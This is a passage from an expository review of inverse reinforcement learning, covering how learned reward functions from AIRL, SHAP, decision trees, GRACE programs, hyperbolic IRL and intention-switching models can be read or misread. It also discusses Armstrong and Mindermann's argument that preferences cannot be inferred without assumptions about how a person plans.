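People's behaviour does not determine the shape of a trace, so a trace is not a reliable record of when a day was more or less rewarding. Everyone passes through nine o'clock exactly once, whatever they do. If the reward for every activity at nine o'clock rose by 10, nobody would have a reason to act differently, yet every trace would gain a peak. People's choices can show whether working at nine is better for them than shopping at nine, but not whether nine o'clock is better than noon.

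Fu and colleagues' guarantee does not remove this problem, because their condition about links fails when the state includes the time. A quarter past nine can follow only nine o'clock, and noon can follow only a quarter to twelve, so no state leads to both in one step. At best, g is then correct up to a separate constant for each time of day. An ideal f does not have these free constants, but it has a different meaning. It is high when the person's action is likely under the policy and low when the action is unusual. A trace of f would be nearly flat while someone slept or worked, and drop sharply when they set out at a time that was hard to predict.

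The four clusters are less vulnerable than the shape of any one trace, because clustering usually depends on the differences between people, and adding the same amount to everyone's reward at nine o'clock leaves those unchanged. But the reward network calculates each trace from what the person did, so people with similar days will tend to have similar traces whatever the network has learned. Clustering the diaries directly might produce much the same groups. The reward adds something only where its groups differ from the diary groups, for example by putting together two days that look different but serve the same purpose.

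The way AIRL trains its networks also makes traces of unusual days harder to explain. Fu and colleagues warn that a reward learned by IRL often explains behaviour only near the current policy, because the network can "forget" what it learned from earlier, worse policies. They reduced this effect by mixing in samples from the previous 20 rounds. The network gets little recent training on situations the final policy rarely reaches, so its rewards there may be unreliable.

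### Why students had the highest returns

The researchers also added up each person's rewards to get a return for the day, which they interpreted as the utility, or benefit, that people gain from a sequence of activities. Students had the highest returns. Women made up over 70 per cent of the group with the lowest returns.

These results invite the conclusion that students have the most satisfying days and that women's days are disproportionately unsatisfying. But if the rewards come from f, an ideal discriminator makes each one the logarithm of a probability. Without discounting, their sum is

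$$\sum_t f_t=\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=\log\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The return is the log of the probability that the policy would make all of that person's choices, so it measures how predictable the day was. Suppose the policy gives a student's actual choice a probability of 0.99 at each of the day's 96 steps, because school fixes most of her timetable. Her return is 96 × log 0.99 ≈ −1.0. For a woman who fits errands around part-time work, the probability at each step might be nearer 0.95, which gives a return of 96 × log 0.95 ≈ −4.9. The student's return is higher even if she hates school and the woman likes her day.

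Students' days are probably more regular than most. Tran and colleagues point out that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare, a lack of usable transport or activities missing from the data. Responsibilities such as childcare could also make a person's day harder to predict. Predictability would therefore explain both findings without any difference in how much people enjoy their days. This explanation may still be wrong, because the trained discriminator will not have been ideal. The researchers could test it by comparing each person's return with the log-probability of their day under the policy. If the two rose and fell together almost perfectly, the returns would add little information to the policy.

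The returns might instead come from g, the part of the output meant to represent the reward. This makes less difference than one might expect. When we add up f over a day of T steps, discounting at the same rate as in training, the h terms cancel, as they do in any reward shaping, except at the beginning and the end:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t g_t=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t f_t+h(s_0)-\gamma^{T}h(s_T)$$

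If the model treats two people as the same type and they begin and end the day in the same states, their h terms are equal, so the person with the higher return from f also has the higher return from g. With an ideal discriminator and no discounting, this is again the person whose day was more probable. For a student and a retired person, h(s₀) can differ, so the ranking by g may not match the ranking by f.

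### Comparing one person's return with another's

The term h(s₀) might appear to supply what a comparison between people needs. Tran and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a true reward, in a model without discounting where each action has a certain outcome. With the noise set to 1 and the final state worth nothing, it rearranges to

$$\sum_t r_t=\log P(\text{day})+V(s_0)$$

The soft value V(s₀) is what a person can expect from the day at its start. Comparing it between students and retired people would show which group is better off, but we cannot infer it from their choices. If we add 1 to a student's reward for every quarter of an hour, whatever she does, her return rises by 96 but her behavior stays the same, because every possible day improves by the same amount. Tran and colleagues describe such constant shifts as harmless when the number of steps is fixed. That is true for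 predicting what she will do, but a shift can move her from the bottom to the top of a ranking of people by V(s₀).

AIRL's guarantee does not help here either. People's occupation, age and sex do not normally change from one quarter of an hour to the next, so if the state includes them, no chain of links connects the states of different types of people, and each type has its own free constant. A single network trained on everyone will still produce a specific difference in reward between students and pensioners. But if the rewards come from g, the size of that difference depends partly on things like the network's design and starting weights, because changing it by a constant would not make the discriminator less accurate.

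An analyst could avoid the free constants by giving the reward network no information about who the person is. All 21,936 people would then share one reward function, and their returns would differ only because their days did. This assumes that an hour of study, or of looking after a child, is worth the same to everyone. The comparison would rest on that assumption, which people's choices could not confirm.

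Choices also don't determine the scale of the rewards, as with the two groups of drivers, so one person may have twice as much at stake as another and behave the same way. Tran and colleagues conclude that the raw size of a neural network reward is not an economic utility. They ask researchers to state which comparisons the data determine and to set the scale explicitly.

Returns are more informative when compared within one type of person. If the model of choice is correct, and two people of the same type start and finish in the same situation, the one with the higher return had the kind of day that such people more often choose. The higher return therefore reflects what people of that type tend to prefer, given their timetable and duties. Determining whether Singapore's students are better off than its women with the lowest returns requires information from outside the travel diary, such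 as how satisfied people say they are.

Tran and colleagues accept that the study turned a policy into readable decision rules and examined its rewards over short and long periods. They think it is still unclear whether the data determine the rewards and whether the rewards would stay the same if the transport system changed. They also find that work of this kind has not yet shown that learned rewards can support judgements about welfare.

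### Crediting individual features

Instead of fitting a surrogate or adding up rewards, a researcher can ask how much each input contributed to a particular output. *Discovering Cyclists' Visual Preferences Through Shared Bike Trajectories and Street View Images* (2024) does this for a deep maximum entropy reward, in order to learn how the built environment influences where people cycle. It uses SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Here the features are the participants, and the network's output is what they produce together. If N is the set of all n features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, the share of feature i is

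$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the reward, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a cyclist's reward for a street is 0 with neither trees nor light traffic, 2 with trees alone, 0 with light traffic alone and 5 with both. Trees add 2 if they come first and 5 if they come second, so their share is 3.5. Light traffic adds 0 or 3, so its share is 1.5. The shares add up to the full reward of 5, but they do not show that light traffic is worth nothing to the cyclist on a street without trees.

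SHAP works on the deep model itself, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with a simpler copy. But it can explain only the network's output. Applied to a log-policy reward, it would show which features make an action probable, and it might attribute a street's high reward to its trees when cyclists use the street because it leads to a park. SHAP also needs a rule for estimating the output without a given feature, usually by substituting typical values from elsewhere in the data. If leafy streets are nearly always quiet, the calculation relies on combinations that cyclists have rarely encountered, such as a leafy but busy street.

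In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency methods, which highlight the inputs to which an output is most sensitive, to learned rewards. They found that the rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment, so saliency methods can help identify a reward that is likely to fail elsewhere. But the methods also often highlighted irrelevant changes in the reward. Michaud and colleagues suggest that interpreting a reward may need very different methods from interpreting a policy. One reason is that very different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so a prominent feature of a reward map may have no effect on behaviour.

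Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, convert a learned reward into a simpler equivalent one before displaying it. The simplified rewards were often much easier to understand. Someone checking whether a robot's reward will produce good behaviour can use any equivalent reward in the environment for which the equivalence holds.

However, the simplest equivalent reward may not be the person's true reward. Suppose we measure simplicity by adding up the absolute values of the rewards, where a lower score is simpler. The shopper's true reward, −1 for going and 2 for buying, scores 3. The equivalent reward of the woman who doesn't mind the trip but hates leaving empty-handed, 1 for buying and −1 for leaving, scores 2.

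## Reward functions built to be readable

A researcher can restrict the reward to a form that people can read, instead of training a neural network and explaining it afterward. The reward that people read then also generates the predictions, whereas an explanation fitted after training, such as a surrogate model, may not match the model that makes them. But every readable form rules out some preferences, and if a person has one of those, the fitted reward will be easy to read but will misdescribe what that person prefers.

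### Additive rewards and decision trees

An additive reward keeps the sum of a linear reward but replaces each weight with a curve. The term for such a curve in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) is a shape function. With the same features f₁ to f_K as in a linear reward, the formula becomes

$$r(s,a)=c+\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\big(f_k(s,a)\big)$$

where gₖ is the curve for feature k and c is a constant. For a commuter, one curve might show that the first twenty minutes of a journey cost her almost nothing and that each later minute costs more than the last. Each feature appears in only one curve, so a reader can take in the curves one at a time. For the same reason, an additive reward, like a linear one, cannot represent her dislike of cycling in the rain.

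A decision tree can represent the commuter's reward function. A tree sorts situations by yes-or-no questions, and all the situations that reach the same end point, or leaf, have the same reward. The commuter's tree needs two questions, whether she is cycling and whether it is raining. Her reward is 0 if she is not cycling, −5 if she is cycling in the rain, and 1 if she is cycling in dry weather. Trees are worse at representing smooth trade-offs. For a driver who will pay 20 cents for each minute saved, a tree has to divide minutes and dollars into ranges, and narrower ranges require a larger tree.

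In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), Bewley, Lawry and colleagues learned reward functions in the form of decision trees for three simulated aircraft-handling tasks. They used judgements about which of two recorded flights was better, rather than the choices of someone pursuing a goal. The trees had about 20 leaves and were broadly competitive with neural network rewards. Each split in a tree tested a single feature. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) defends this restriction on the ground that rules combining several features are far harder to interpret when there are many features.

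The method first estimates a score per step for each flight. A leaf's reward is the average score of the flights that passed through it, weighted by how long each one spent there. If a leaf contains 30 steps from a flight with a score of 1 per step and 10 from a flight with a score of 0, its reward is 0.75. A leaf can therefore have a high reward because good flights passed through it, even if what they did there didn't make them good. For example, if every well-flown approach happened to begin with a left turn, the tree would reward turning left.

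In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) used softer trees, in which a situation goes partly down each branch and its reward is a weighted average over all the leaves. Averaging makes the tree easier to train, but the reward can no longer be traced to a few decisions. Using only the most probable leaf makes the reward traceable again, but Kalra and Brown found that the smoother, averaged reward tends to be better for training an agent.

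### How fraudsters respond to a rejected payment

A linear reward can represent combinations of features, but only those the analyst lists in advance. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) built such a reward from records of the payment company Ant International. At each step, a fraudster chooses a card, a device, an amount and how long to wait. The researchers formed combinations by multiplying features of the previous payment's outcome by features of the next action. One product equals 1 if a fraudster switches cards but keeps the same device right after the risk system rejects a payment, and 0 otherwise. Its weight shows how much that response adds to the reward.

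He and colleagues used the model to generate artificial fraud, which they added to the training data of four fraud detectors. On the company's own detector, the AUC (the chance of ranking a random fraudulent payment above a random legitimate one) rose by 0.39 percentage points. Sequences from behaviour cloning lowered it by 0.14 points. When the researchers removed the combinations from the reward, the model's generated data lowered it by 0.26 points. On another detector, repeating real cases of fraud worked better than adding generated ones. In a 30-day live trial, the generated data helped the company catch 393 more fraudulent payments and prevent $9,738 in losses.

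These results are better evidence that the generated data is useful than that the reward explains fraudsters' behavior. The linear reward guided the training of a separate neural network, which generated the artificial payments. Varied examples can improve a detector even if the reward misdescribes what fraudsters want.

The researchers also examined the reward more directly and found that, in one real sequence, it gave high values to rapid retries with several cards at the same amount, followed by more retries at a lower amount. They turned this pattern into a rule, which matched 3.95 per cent of fraudulent sequences and 0.25 per cent of legitimate ones. The pattern is about 16 times as common in fraud, but if one sequence in a hundred were fraudulent, about 86 per cent of the matches would be legitimate. The rule also does not show why fraudsters behave this way. Someone who retries at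 a lower amount may prefer small payments, or may believe that the first amount exceeded the card's limit.

### Rewards written as program code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for the relevant combinations. Given some expert behaviour and some random behaviour, the model writes several short Python programs that each take a state and return a reward. A score based on the adversarial IRL discriminator measures how well each program separates expert states from the others. For up to 100 rounds, the search picks programs, favouring those with high scores, gives the language model the states they misclassified, and prompts it for a corrected version.

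Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as going to a red ball. They gave GRACE eight expert demonstrations per task and GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, 2,000. When a single reward had to cover many tasks, agents trained on GRACE's reward program succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for GAIL and 95 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. GRACE also matched or beat adversarial methods on three of four simulated robots. It did worse on the fourth and most complicated, a humanoid, probably because language models handle long lists of numbers poorly.

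A program can in principle represent almost any preference, so the practical limits are what the language model can write and what information the features contain. For example, Sapora and colleagues note that a reward for walking up to a cat is hard to write as code if the input is an image.

The BabyAI demonstrations came from a program that solves the tasks optimally. The only human behaviour that Sapora and colleagues used was 28 recordings of people operating the clock on an Android phone, 12 of them setting a timer and the rest starting or pausing a stopwatch. These people were carrying out set tasks, and most of the contrasting examples came from other apps, such as the calculator. The researchers tested whether an agent could learn the tasks from the resulting rewards, but not whether the rewards predict how a person would do them, so GRACE has not yet been tested on choices like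 those of a commuter or a museum visitor.

The program for setting a timer is easy to read but could mislead as an explanation of what people want. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, something more for each correct digit and 100 for the right time. The points for digits do not mean that people value typing them for its own sake. Partial credit helps an agent to learn, and Sapora and colleagues ask the language model to add it when a correct reward trains an agent poorly. In the task of going to a particular door, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those trained on the true reward. A reward can evidently train agents better than the true one without being a better account of what the demonstrator wanted.

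### Distance from an ideal point

Hyperbolic IRL gets its combinations from geometry, so nobody has to list them. Rusu and Praturu set the reward to

$$R(s)=-\tfrac12\,d\big(\phi(s),\theta\big)^2$$

where φ(s) is the list of features in state s and θ is a learned point with one coordinate per feature. The coordinates of θ are ideal values, and the reward falls as the situation moves away from them. In ordinary flat space, d² is the sum of the squared differences, so the reward is additive, with one parabola for each feature. The hyperbolic version measures distance in a curved space, where the room around a point grows exponentially with distance. It gives each list an extra coordinate, φ₀ = √(1 + φ₁² + … + φₙ²) and likewise θ₀, and then uses

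$$d=\operatorname{arcosh}\big(\theta_0\phi_0-\theta_1\phi_1-\dots-\theta_n\phi_n\big)$$

All the features enter φ₀ together under a square root, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. This formula is for a curvature of −1, but Rusu and Praturu also tried −4 and −25, which bend the space more.

Their first test was Objectworld, an artificial grid of coloured objects with a known reward that depends on only two of the colours. A cell is worth 1 if it is near objects of both colours, −1 if it is near the first colour alone and 0 otherwise. Moving away from the first colour lowers the reward by 1 when the second is nearby and raises it by 1 when it is not. No additive reward can produce both changes, but a hyperbolic reward can, even with only two parameters. In this example, a distance of 0 means near and 1 means far, and the ideal point is (0.41, 0.36).

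| Situation | True reward | Hyperbolic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near both colours | 1 | −0.136 |
| Near the second only | 0 | −0.195 |
| Far from both | 0 | −0.197 |
| Near the first only | −1 | −0.241 |

The hyperbolic reward puts the best and worst situations in the right places, although the differences are far too small.

Rusu and Praturu found the best behaviour under each learned reward and calculated how much true return it lost. On a 32 by 32 grid with 50 objects, the hyperbolic rewards lost less than linear, flat-distance or neural network rewards. They also did best in a transfer test on new grids with the objects moved. The task suits hyperbolic rewards because its true reward depends on a combination of features, but the neural network did worse with the same examples even though it can also represent combinations.

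The form has only one ideal point, so it cannot represent a visitor who likes to see a sculpture either from very close or from across the room. It also cannot represent a visitor who is indifferent to a feature, because each coordinate changes which value of the feature is ideal, but none makes the reward ignore it.

### Visitors to a ceramics gallery

The museum data came from ten overhead cameras in a gallery with 13 exhibits at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. Rusu and Praturu divided the floor into 30-centimetre squares and modelled each visitor as staying put or moving one square at a time. The features were the visitor's distance to each exhibit and two coordinates on the floor. Of the 26 recorded visits, they used 18 for fitting, four for validation and four for testing.

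For each test visit, they generated ten simulated visits from the same starting point. They measured the distance between the real and simulated visitors, both on average over the whole visit and at the end. The hyperbolic reward with a curvature of −4 had the smallest error on both measures and used 15 parameters, compared with 1,601 for the neural network.

Eighteen visits are very few for training a network of that size, so its worse result is weak evidence of how it would do with thousands. The linear and flat-distance rewards also had 15 parameters, so the advantage over them must come from the reward's shape. With four test visitors, though, one unusual visit could change the ranking.

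The researchers then looked for interactions between exhibits. For each pair, they set both distances to 0.1 or 0.9 of their range, held every other feature at its median and calculated

$$\Delta=R(\text{far},\text{far})-R(\text{far},\text{near})-R(\text{near},\text{far})+R(\text{near},\text{near})$$

This quantity, called the conjunctive effect, is zero for any additive reward. In the Objectworld example, with near coded as 0 and far as 1, it is 2 for the true reward and about 0.10 for the hyperbolic one. In the gallery, the eight pairs with the strongest effects all included exhibit 3 or exhibit 12.

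To check that these interactions were not produced by the formula alone, Rusu and Praturu recorded each visitor's closest approach to each exhibit. For each of the 78 pairs, they calculated whether visitors who approached one exhibit closely also tended to approach the other. This measure had a correlation of 0.52 with the conjunctive effect. Because the pairs share exhibits, an ordinary significance test would be misleading, so they shuffled the exhibit labels 10,000 times and obtained a p-value of 0.0026. Allowing for the distance between exhibits made little difference.

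They contrast this result with correlations near zero for the linear and flat-distance rewards. But those rewards could not have passed the check, because they have no interactions by construction. The neural network, which could have passed, had a correlation of 0.21 (p = 0.084).

The check shows that the fitted reward reflects something about which exhibits people visit together, but it is weaker evidence that visitors value the combination. People who like two exhibits for separate reasons will walk to one and then the other, and a group of them among visitors with different tastes would produce the same correlation. The conjunctive effect, by contrast, concerns being near both exhibits at the same moment. It also relies on impossible situations, because a visitor's position fixes all 13 distances, so nobody can move towards exhibit 12 while every other distance stays at its median. An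 additive reward with a flexible curve for each exhibit might give nearly the same values as the fitted reward at every spot where a person can stand.

The formula also makes it likely that some exhibits, such as 3 and 12, will be central. It combines all the features into a single distance, so an exhibit with an extreme coordinate tends to interact strongly with all the others. The 78 interactions follow from 15 fitted numbers, so they are not 78 separate findings.

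### Rewards that switch or drift

All the visitors in the analysis started and ended at the door. A reward that depends only on position cannot explain this. If the door is worth more than the exhibits, a visitor has no reason to leave it, and if it is worth less, she has no reason to go back. Either the state must include what she has already seen, or her reward must change during the visit.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, let it change. Their model has K rewards, each with its own policy πₖ. A small neural network keeps a running summary of the sequence so far and estimates the probability fₖ that reward k is active:

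$$P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{history})=\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(\text{history})\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Training alternates between assigning the observed steps to the rewards and refitting each reward to its assigned steps. A person can read each reward as a map of where the decision maker wants to go, but can't read the rule for switching between rewards in the same way, because it is inside a neural network.

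They applied the model to ten thirsty mice that had spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. With K set to 3, one reward led to the water port, one led back to the entrance, and the third, which they labelled exploration, had no clear target. That label covers a lot of behaviour, because *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, the original study of these animals, found that they spent 90 per cent of their time in the maze exploring.

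Sheng and colleagues also used recordings of people steering robot arms by remote control. With four rewards, the steps fell into groups that they named approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. These names describe movements more than aims, since a person who carries a cup usually wants it to end up somewhere. Converting their results on held-out sequences into the typical probability that the model gave to the action actually taken gives these figures:

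| Number of rewards | Mice in the labyrinth | People steering robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 16% |
| 3 | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 56% | 31% |
| 6 | 59% | 44% |

Adding rewards improved the fit in both cases. The researchers stopped at four for the robot arms because further rewards corresponded to brief gripper adjustments that they could not name. The figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the network that decides which reward is active receives the current action as an input. Part of the model's success may therefore come from assigning each action, after the fact, to a reward that suits it, which gets easier as the number of rewards grows.

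In a simulation with known rewards, an agent headed for a goal but became more likely to give up each time it met a barrier. The switching model estimated the value of giving up more accurately than a model with one fixed reward (an error of 5.60 versus 6.74), but it was slightly less accurate for the value of the goal (2.40 versus 2.06).

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) lets both the rewards and the switches between them depend on recent history, and reports better results on animal behaviour than models without this dependence. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, model both sudden and gradual changes in objectives in one framework. In mice hunting crickets, they found a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during a trial. In mice learning a labyrinth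 with cues, they estimated how the rewards changed as the animals learned. The models did well on one-step accuracy, predicting held-out actions, and on a form of rollout accuracy, generating long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance.

The same idea could apply to people. The players in Oliveira and colleagues' cooking game shared about twice as many onions after receiving help, which a single fixed reward could not represent. A drifting reward could, but it can also reflect changes unrelated to what a person wants. A mouse that discovers where the water is will take a shorter route without being any thirstier. If the model treats the mouse's knowledge of the maze as fixed, its estimate of the reward for the corridors along the way will rise. The same problem would arise with a commuter who finds a more reliable weather forecast.

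Names for the rewards are also easier to check in mice than in people. The experimenters had restricted the animals' water, so they had independent grounds for calling one reward thirst. Researchers seldom control people's motives this way, but they can ask people what they were trying to do.

### Readable and wrong

Kalra and Brown show how a short reward can be wrong without anyone noticing. In CartPole, a standard simulation, a moving cart has to keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright and stay within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. They used comparisons between random runs to learn a reward in the form of a decision tree with three questions. The tree rewarded small pole angles but had no clear boundary for the cart's position, because in random runs the pole usually fell long before the cart ran out of track. From the normal starting position, an agent trained on this reward did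 about as well as one trained on a neural network reward, so its performance did not reveal the error, but reading the tree did.

GRACE made similar mistakes. When the task was to open two doors in a given order, it often proposed a program that ignored the order. Random behaviour rarely exposes this mistake, because an agent acting at random seldom opens both doors in any order. When the task was to move two balls into different rooms, some of its programs checked that the agent had picked up and dropped both balls but not where it had dropped them. Sapora and colleagues point out that one relevant counterexample can correct such errors.

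Kalra and Brown, like Sapora and colleagues, could recognise the mistakes because they knew the task. Researchers studying commuters or museum visitors do not know the right reward in advance, so they could easily take a plausible mistake for a discovery.

People can also misinterpret a reward that is correct and has few parameters. Rusu and Praturu coloured each exhibit on the gallery plan by the size of its coordinate, |θₖ|, and interpreted this size as the reward the exhibit contributes on its own. But in a distance-based reward, the coordinate is an ideal distance. A coordinate of 0 means that visitors would like to stand right beside the exhibit, yet the plan would show it as unimportant. A large negative coordinate means strong attraction and a large positive one means strong avoidance, but the plan would show both in the same colour.

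If an analyst reads the coordinates correctly, the reward gives predictions that a museum could check. Under this reward, moving exhibit 12 would change how much visitors gain by approaching exhibit 3, whereas under an additive reward it would not.

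## What the method assumes about how people plan

To infer a reward, an observer needs a planning model, which is an assumption about how a person turns rewards into actions. If the planning model is left completely open, the observer can make any reward fit. An observer who misjudges how far ahead the commuter looks will also misjudge what she likes, as the short-sighted observer did when it took her bus trips as a sign that she disliked cycling.

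### Three explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, but not how rational the person is. The observer looks for both a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The pair fits if p(R) is the person's policy.

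At least three pairs of planning method and reward function fit any behaviour, including the commuter's choice to take the bus on a dry morning with a 60 per cent chance of rain.

| Planner | Reward for the bus | Reward for cycling |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: takes the bus on such mornings, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

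The rational planner's reward here only restates the behaviour, much as the log-policy reward does, so a change in the commuter's working hours could show that it is wrong. The perverse planner is harder to rule out, because every sensible explanation has a perverse counterpart. The shopper's true reward is −1 for going to the shop and 2 for buying. If both signs are reversed and she plans as if every reward had the opposite sign, she still goes 75.5 per cent of the time. When half of trips fail, both explanations predict that she goes 52 per cent of the time, and they will agree in any other environment. An observer who already knows how the shopper plans can work out her reward by watching her in two environments, but this cannot show whether she is seeking her rewards or avoiding them.

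The two explanations have opposite implications for her welfare. Closing the shop permanently would harm her if she wants the goods, but help her if she hates them and perversely keeps buying them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any policy for helping a person of unknown rationality would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under at least one reward that fits the person's behaviour.

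### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. They argue in three steps that this does not help:

1. A program that outputs a fitting planner and reward needs only one more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, and it will output the person's policy. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.
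2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a few more lines to output any of the three pairs in the table. So all three are close to the minimum.
3. The pair that matches our own judgement of the person contains more information than her policy does, so it is more complicated than the three.

The third step is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. A sensible account of a bidder has to include how much of each bid comes from preference and how much from anchoring, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer cannot work out those amounts from the bids alone. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and some participants in a study of gambles changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other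 side.

Simplicity does no better at separating a sensible explanation from its perverse counterpart, which takes only a couple of extra minus signs to write.

### Replies to the argument

One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their proofs to languages in which operations like picking the largest number or changing a sign are short. An analyst could not use the special language to find the sensible pair, since designing it would require already knowing which pair that is.

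Another reply is that the shortest program for the commuter's policy may well contain her four preferences and a routine for solving the Bellman equation. If so, the indifferent planner could be just as short only because it runs that program and relabels the output. An analyst who read the program, instead of looking only at the pair it produces, would find her preferences there. This is a reasonable hope for someone who plans well, but less so for someone with many biases, whose behaviour a short program might generate without containing anything we would recognise as preferences.

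An analyst could also assume that biases are sensible uses of limited brainpower, which would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and point out that it implies that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Asking people how rational they are is unreliable, because their answers can change with something as trivial as question order.

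Armstrong and Mindermann's proposed solution starts from the fact that people constantly attribute preferences and mistakes to one another, and often agree. When a man runs for a bus and misses it, people assume he wanted to catch it. Since behaviour alone cannot justify that conclusion, they must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be enough to infer the rest from data.

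Every application of IRL already makes a strong assumption about how people plan, usually that they choose by the softmax rule and know the true transition probabilities. Inferred rewards may still have value despite the argument above, but a reward offered as an explanation can be no more credible than the planning model used to infer it.

### Mistakes about options, information and plans

A planning model can be wrong in more ordinary ways than mistaking a sensible person for a perverse one. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on IRL with incorrect models, first consider errors about a person's options. If the commuter's bicycle has been stolen and the analyst does not know it, her daily bus trips look like a strong dislike of cycling. Errors about what a person knows cause similar problems. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an algorithm that assumes he knew the opening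 hours will infer that he wanted a walk rather than a coffee. A model that ignores forgetting might infer that someone who keeps resetting a forgotten password enjoys doing so.

Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, such as writing a paper. The work has a utility of −1 whichever day she does it, and she does it on the last day. Steinhardt and Evans used two models to infer how much she cares about finishing. One assumes that she plans perfectly apart from softmax noise. After six days of delay, this model assigns a very high probability to the reward for finishing being too small to justify the work. When she does the work on day nine, the model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of the reward returns to roughly where it began.

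The other model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay sharply reduces the weight of an outcome and further delay reduces it more slowly. Suppose Alice gives tomorrow's effort half the weight of today's. The effort counts as 1 if she does the work now and 0.5 if she leaves it until tomorrow, so waiting looks attractive on each of the first eight days. On the ninth, waiting would mean losing the reward. Under this model, the inferred probability that Alice does not care never becomes high.

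Long-term plans also create a conflict between prediction and explanation. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes he enjoys boring work predicts his action correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that has the right goal but gets his schedule wrong on two days is correct on only 98. One-step accuracy therefore favours the wrong explanation. A transfer test could reveal the error, because if a short cut to the goal appeared, the first model would predict that he carries on with the boring work.

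Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that someone who understands a person's goal should also predict the details of their work better. They reply that in language modelling, models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than models built around it. The available records may also make goals harder to identify. Internet companies hold short snippets of behaviour from huge numbers of people, and even a long record of one student's browsing would show her reading course notes but probably not the exam she was preparing for.

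A transfer test does not always help either. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an always-effective treatment were available, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. A model in which he values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly across a wide range of circumstances. We might still think that he smokes because he is addicted and does not value it, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard IRL would not infer this even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations. They mention proposals to give more weight to the choices people make after long reflection. This would be a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it specifies which behaviour the analyst should trust.

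### Fitting a doctor's beliefs as well as her goals

Some researchers have responded by estimating parts of the planning model. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, accept that some assumptions are necessary but argue that they need not be as strong as perfect rationality. In their framework, the analyst fixes some of the factors that produce a person's behaviour, which include goals, discounting, beliefs and limits on reasoning, and estimates the rest from that behaviour. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which the analyst fixes everything except the reward.

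Medicine is of particular interest because an analyst may want to know how aggressive a doctor is, or how readily she adapts her decisions. A reward alone does not answer these questions. Medicine also suits the framework because researchers often describe a disease with a few stages, such as two to four for progressive dementia. A doctor's beliefs are then a short list of probabilities, one for each stage, that other doctors can read.

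Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of dementia and a memory test comes back negative. The test misses 20 per cent of people with the disease and correctly clears 90 per cent of those without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of dementia is now

$$\frac{0.3\times0.2}{0.3\times0.2+0.7\times0.9}\approx 8.7\%$$

A brain scan has a cost of 1, and finding the disease is worth 20 to the doctor. The chance of dementia is 8.7 per cent, so the scan's expected benefit is 0.087 × 20 ≈ 1.7. She should order it, but she does not. An analyst who assumes her beliefs are accurate must conclude that finding the disease is worth less than 11.5 to her. But she may trust the test too much. If she thinks it misses only 5 per cent of cases, she puts the chance of dementia at 2.3 per cent and the expected benefit at 0.5, which is less than the scan's cost.

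These explanations call for different remedies, because better information would help a doctor who overrates the test but not one who cares too little about missed cases. Her decisions about untested patients could show which explanation is right. For a patient with a 7 per cent risk, she would order a scan if finding the disease is worth 20 to her but not if it is worth 11, provided she judges the risk correctly. Estimating beliefs and goals together therefore works only if the records include decisions that depend on one and not the other. Otherwise the analyst must assume one, for example by taking the value of a diagnosis from a clinical guideline.

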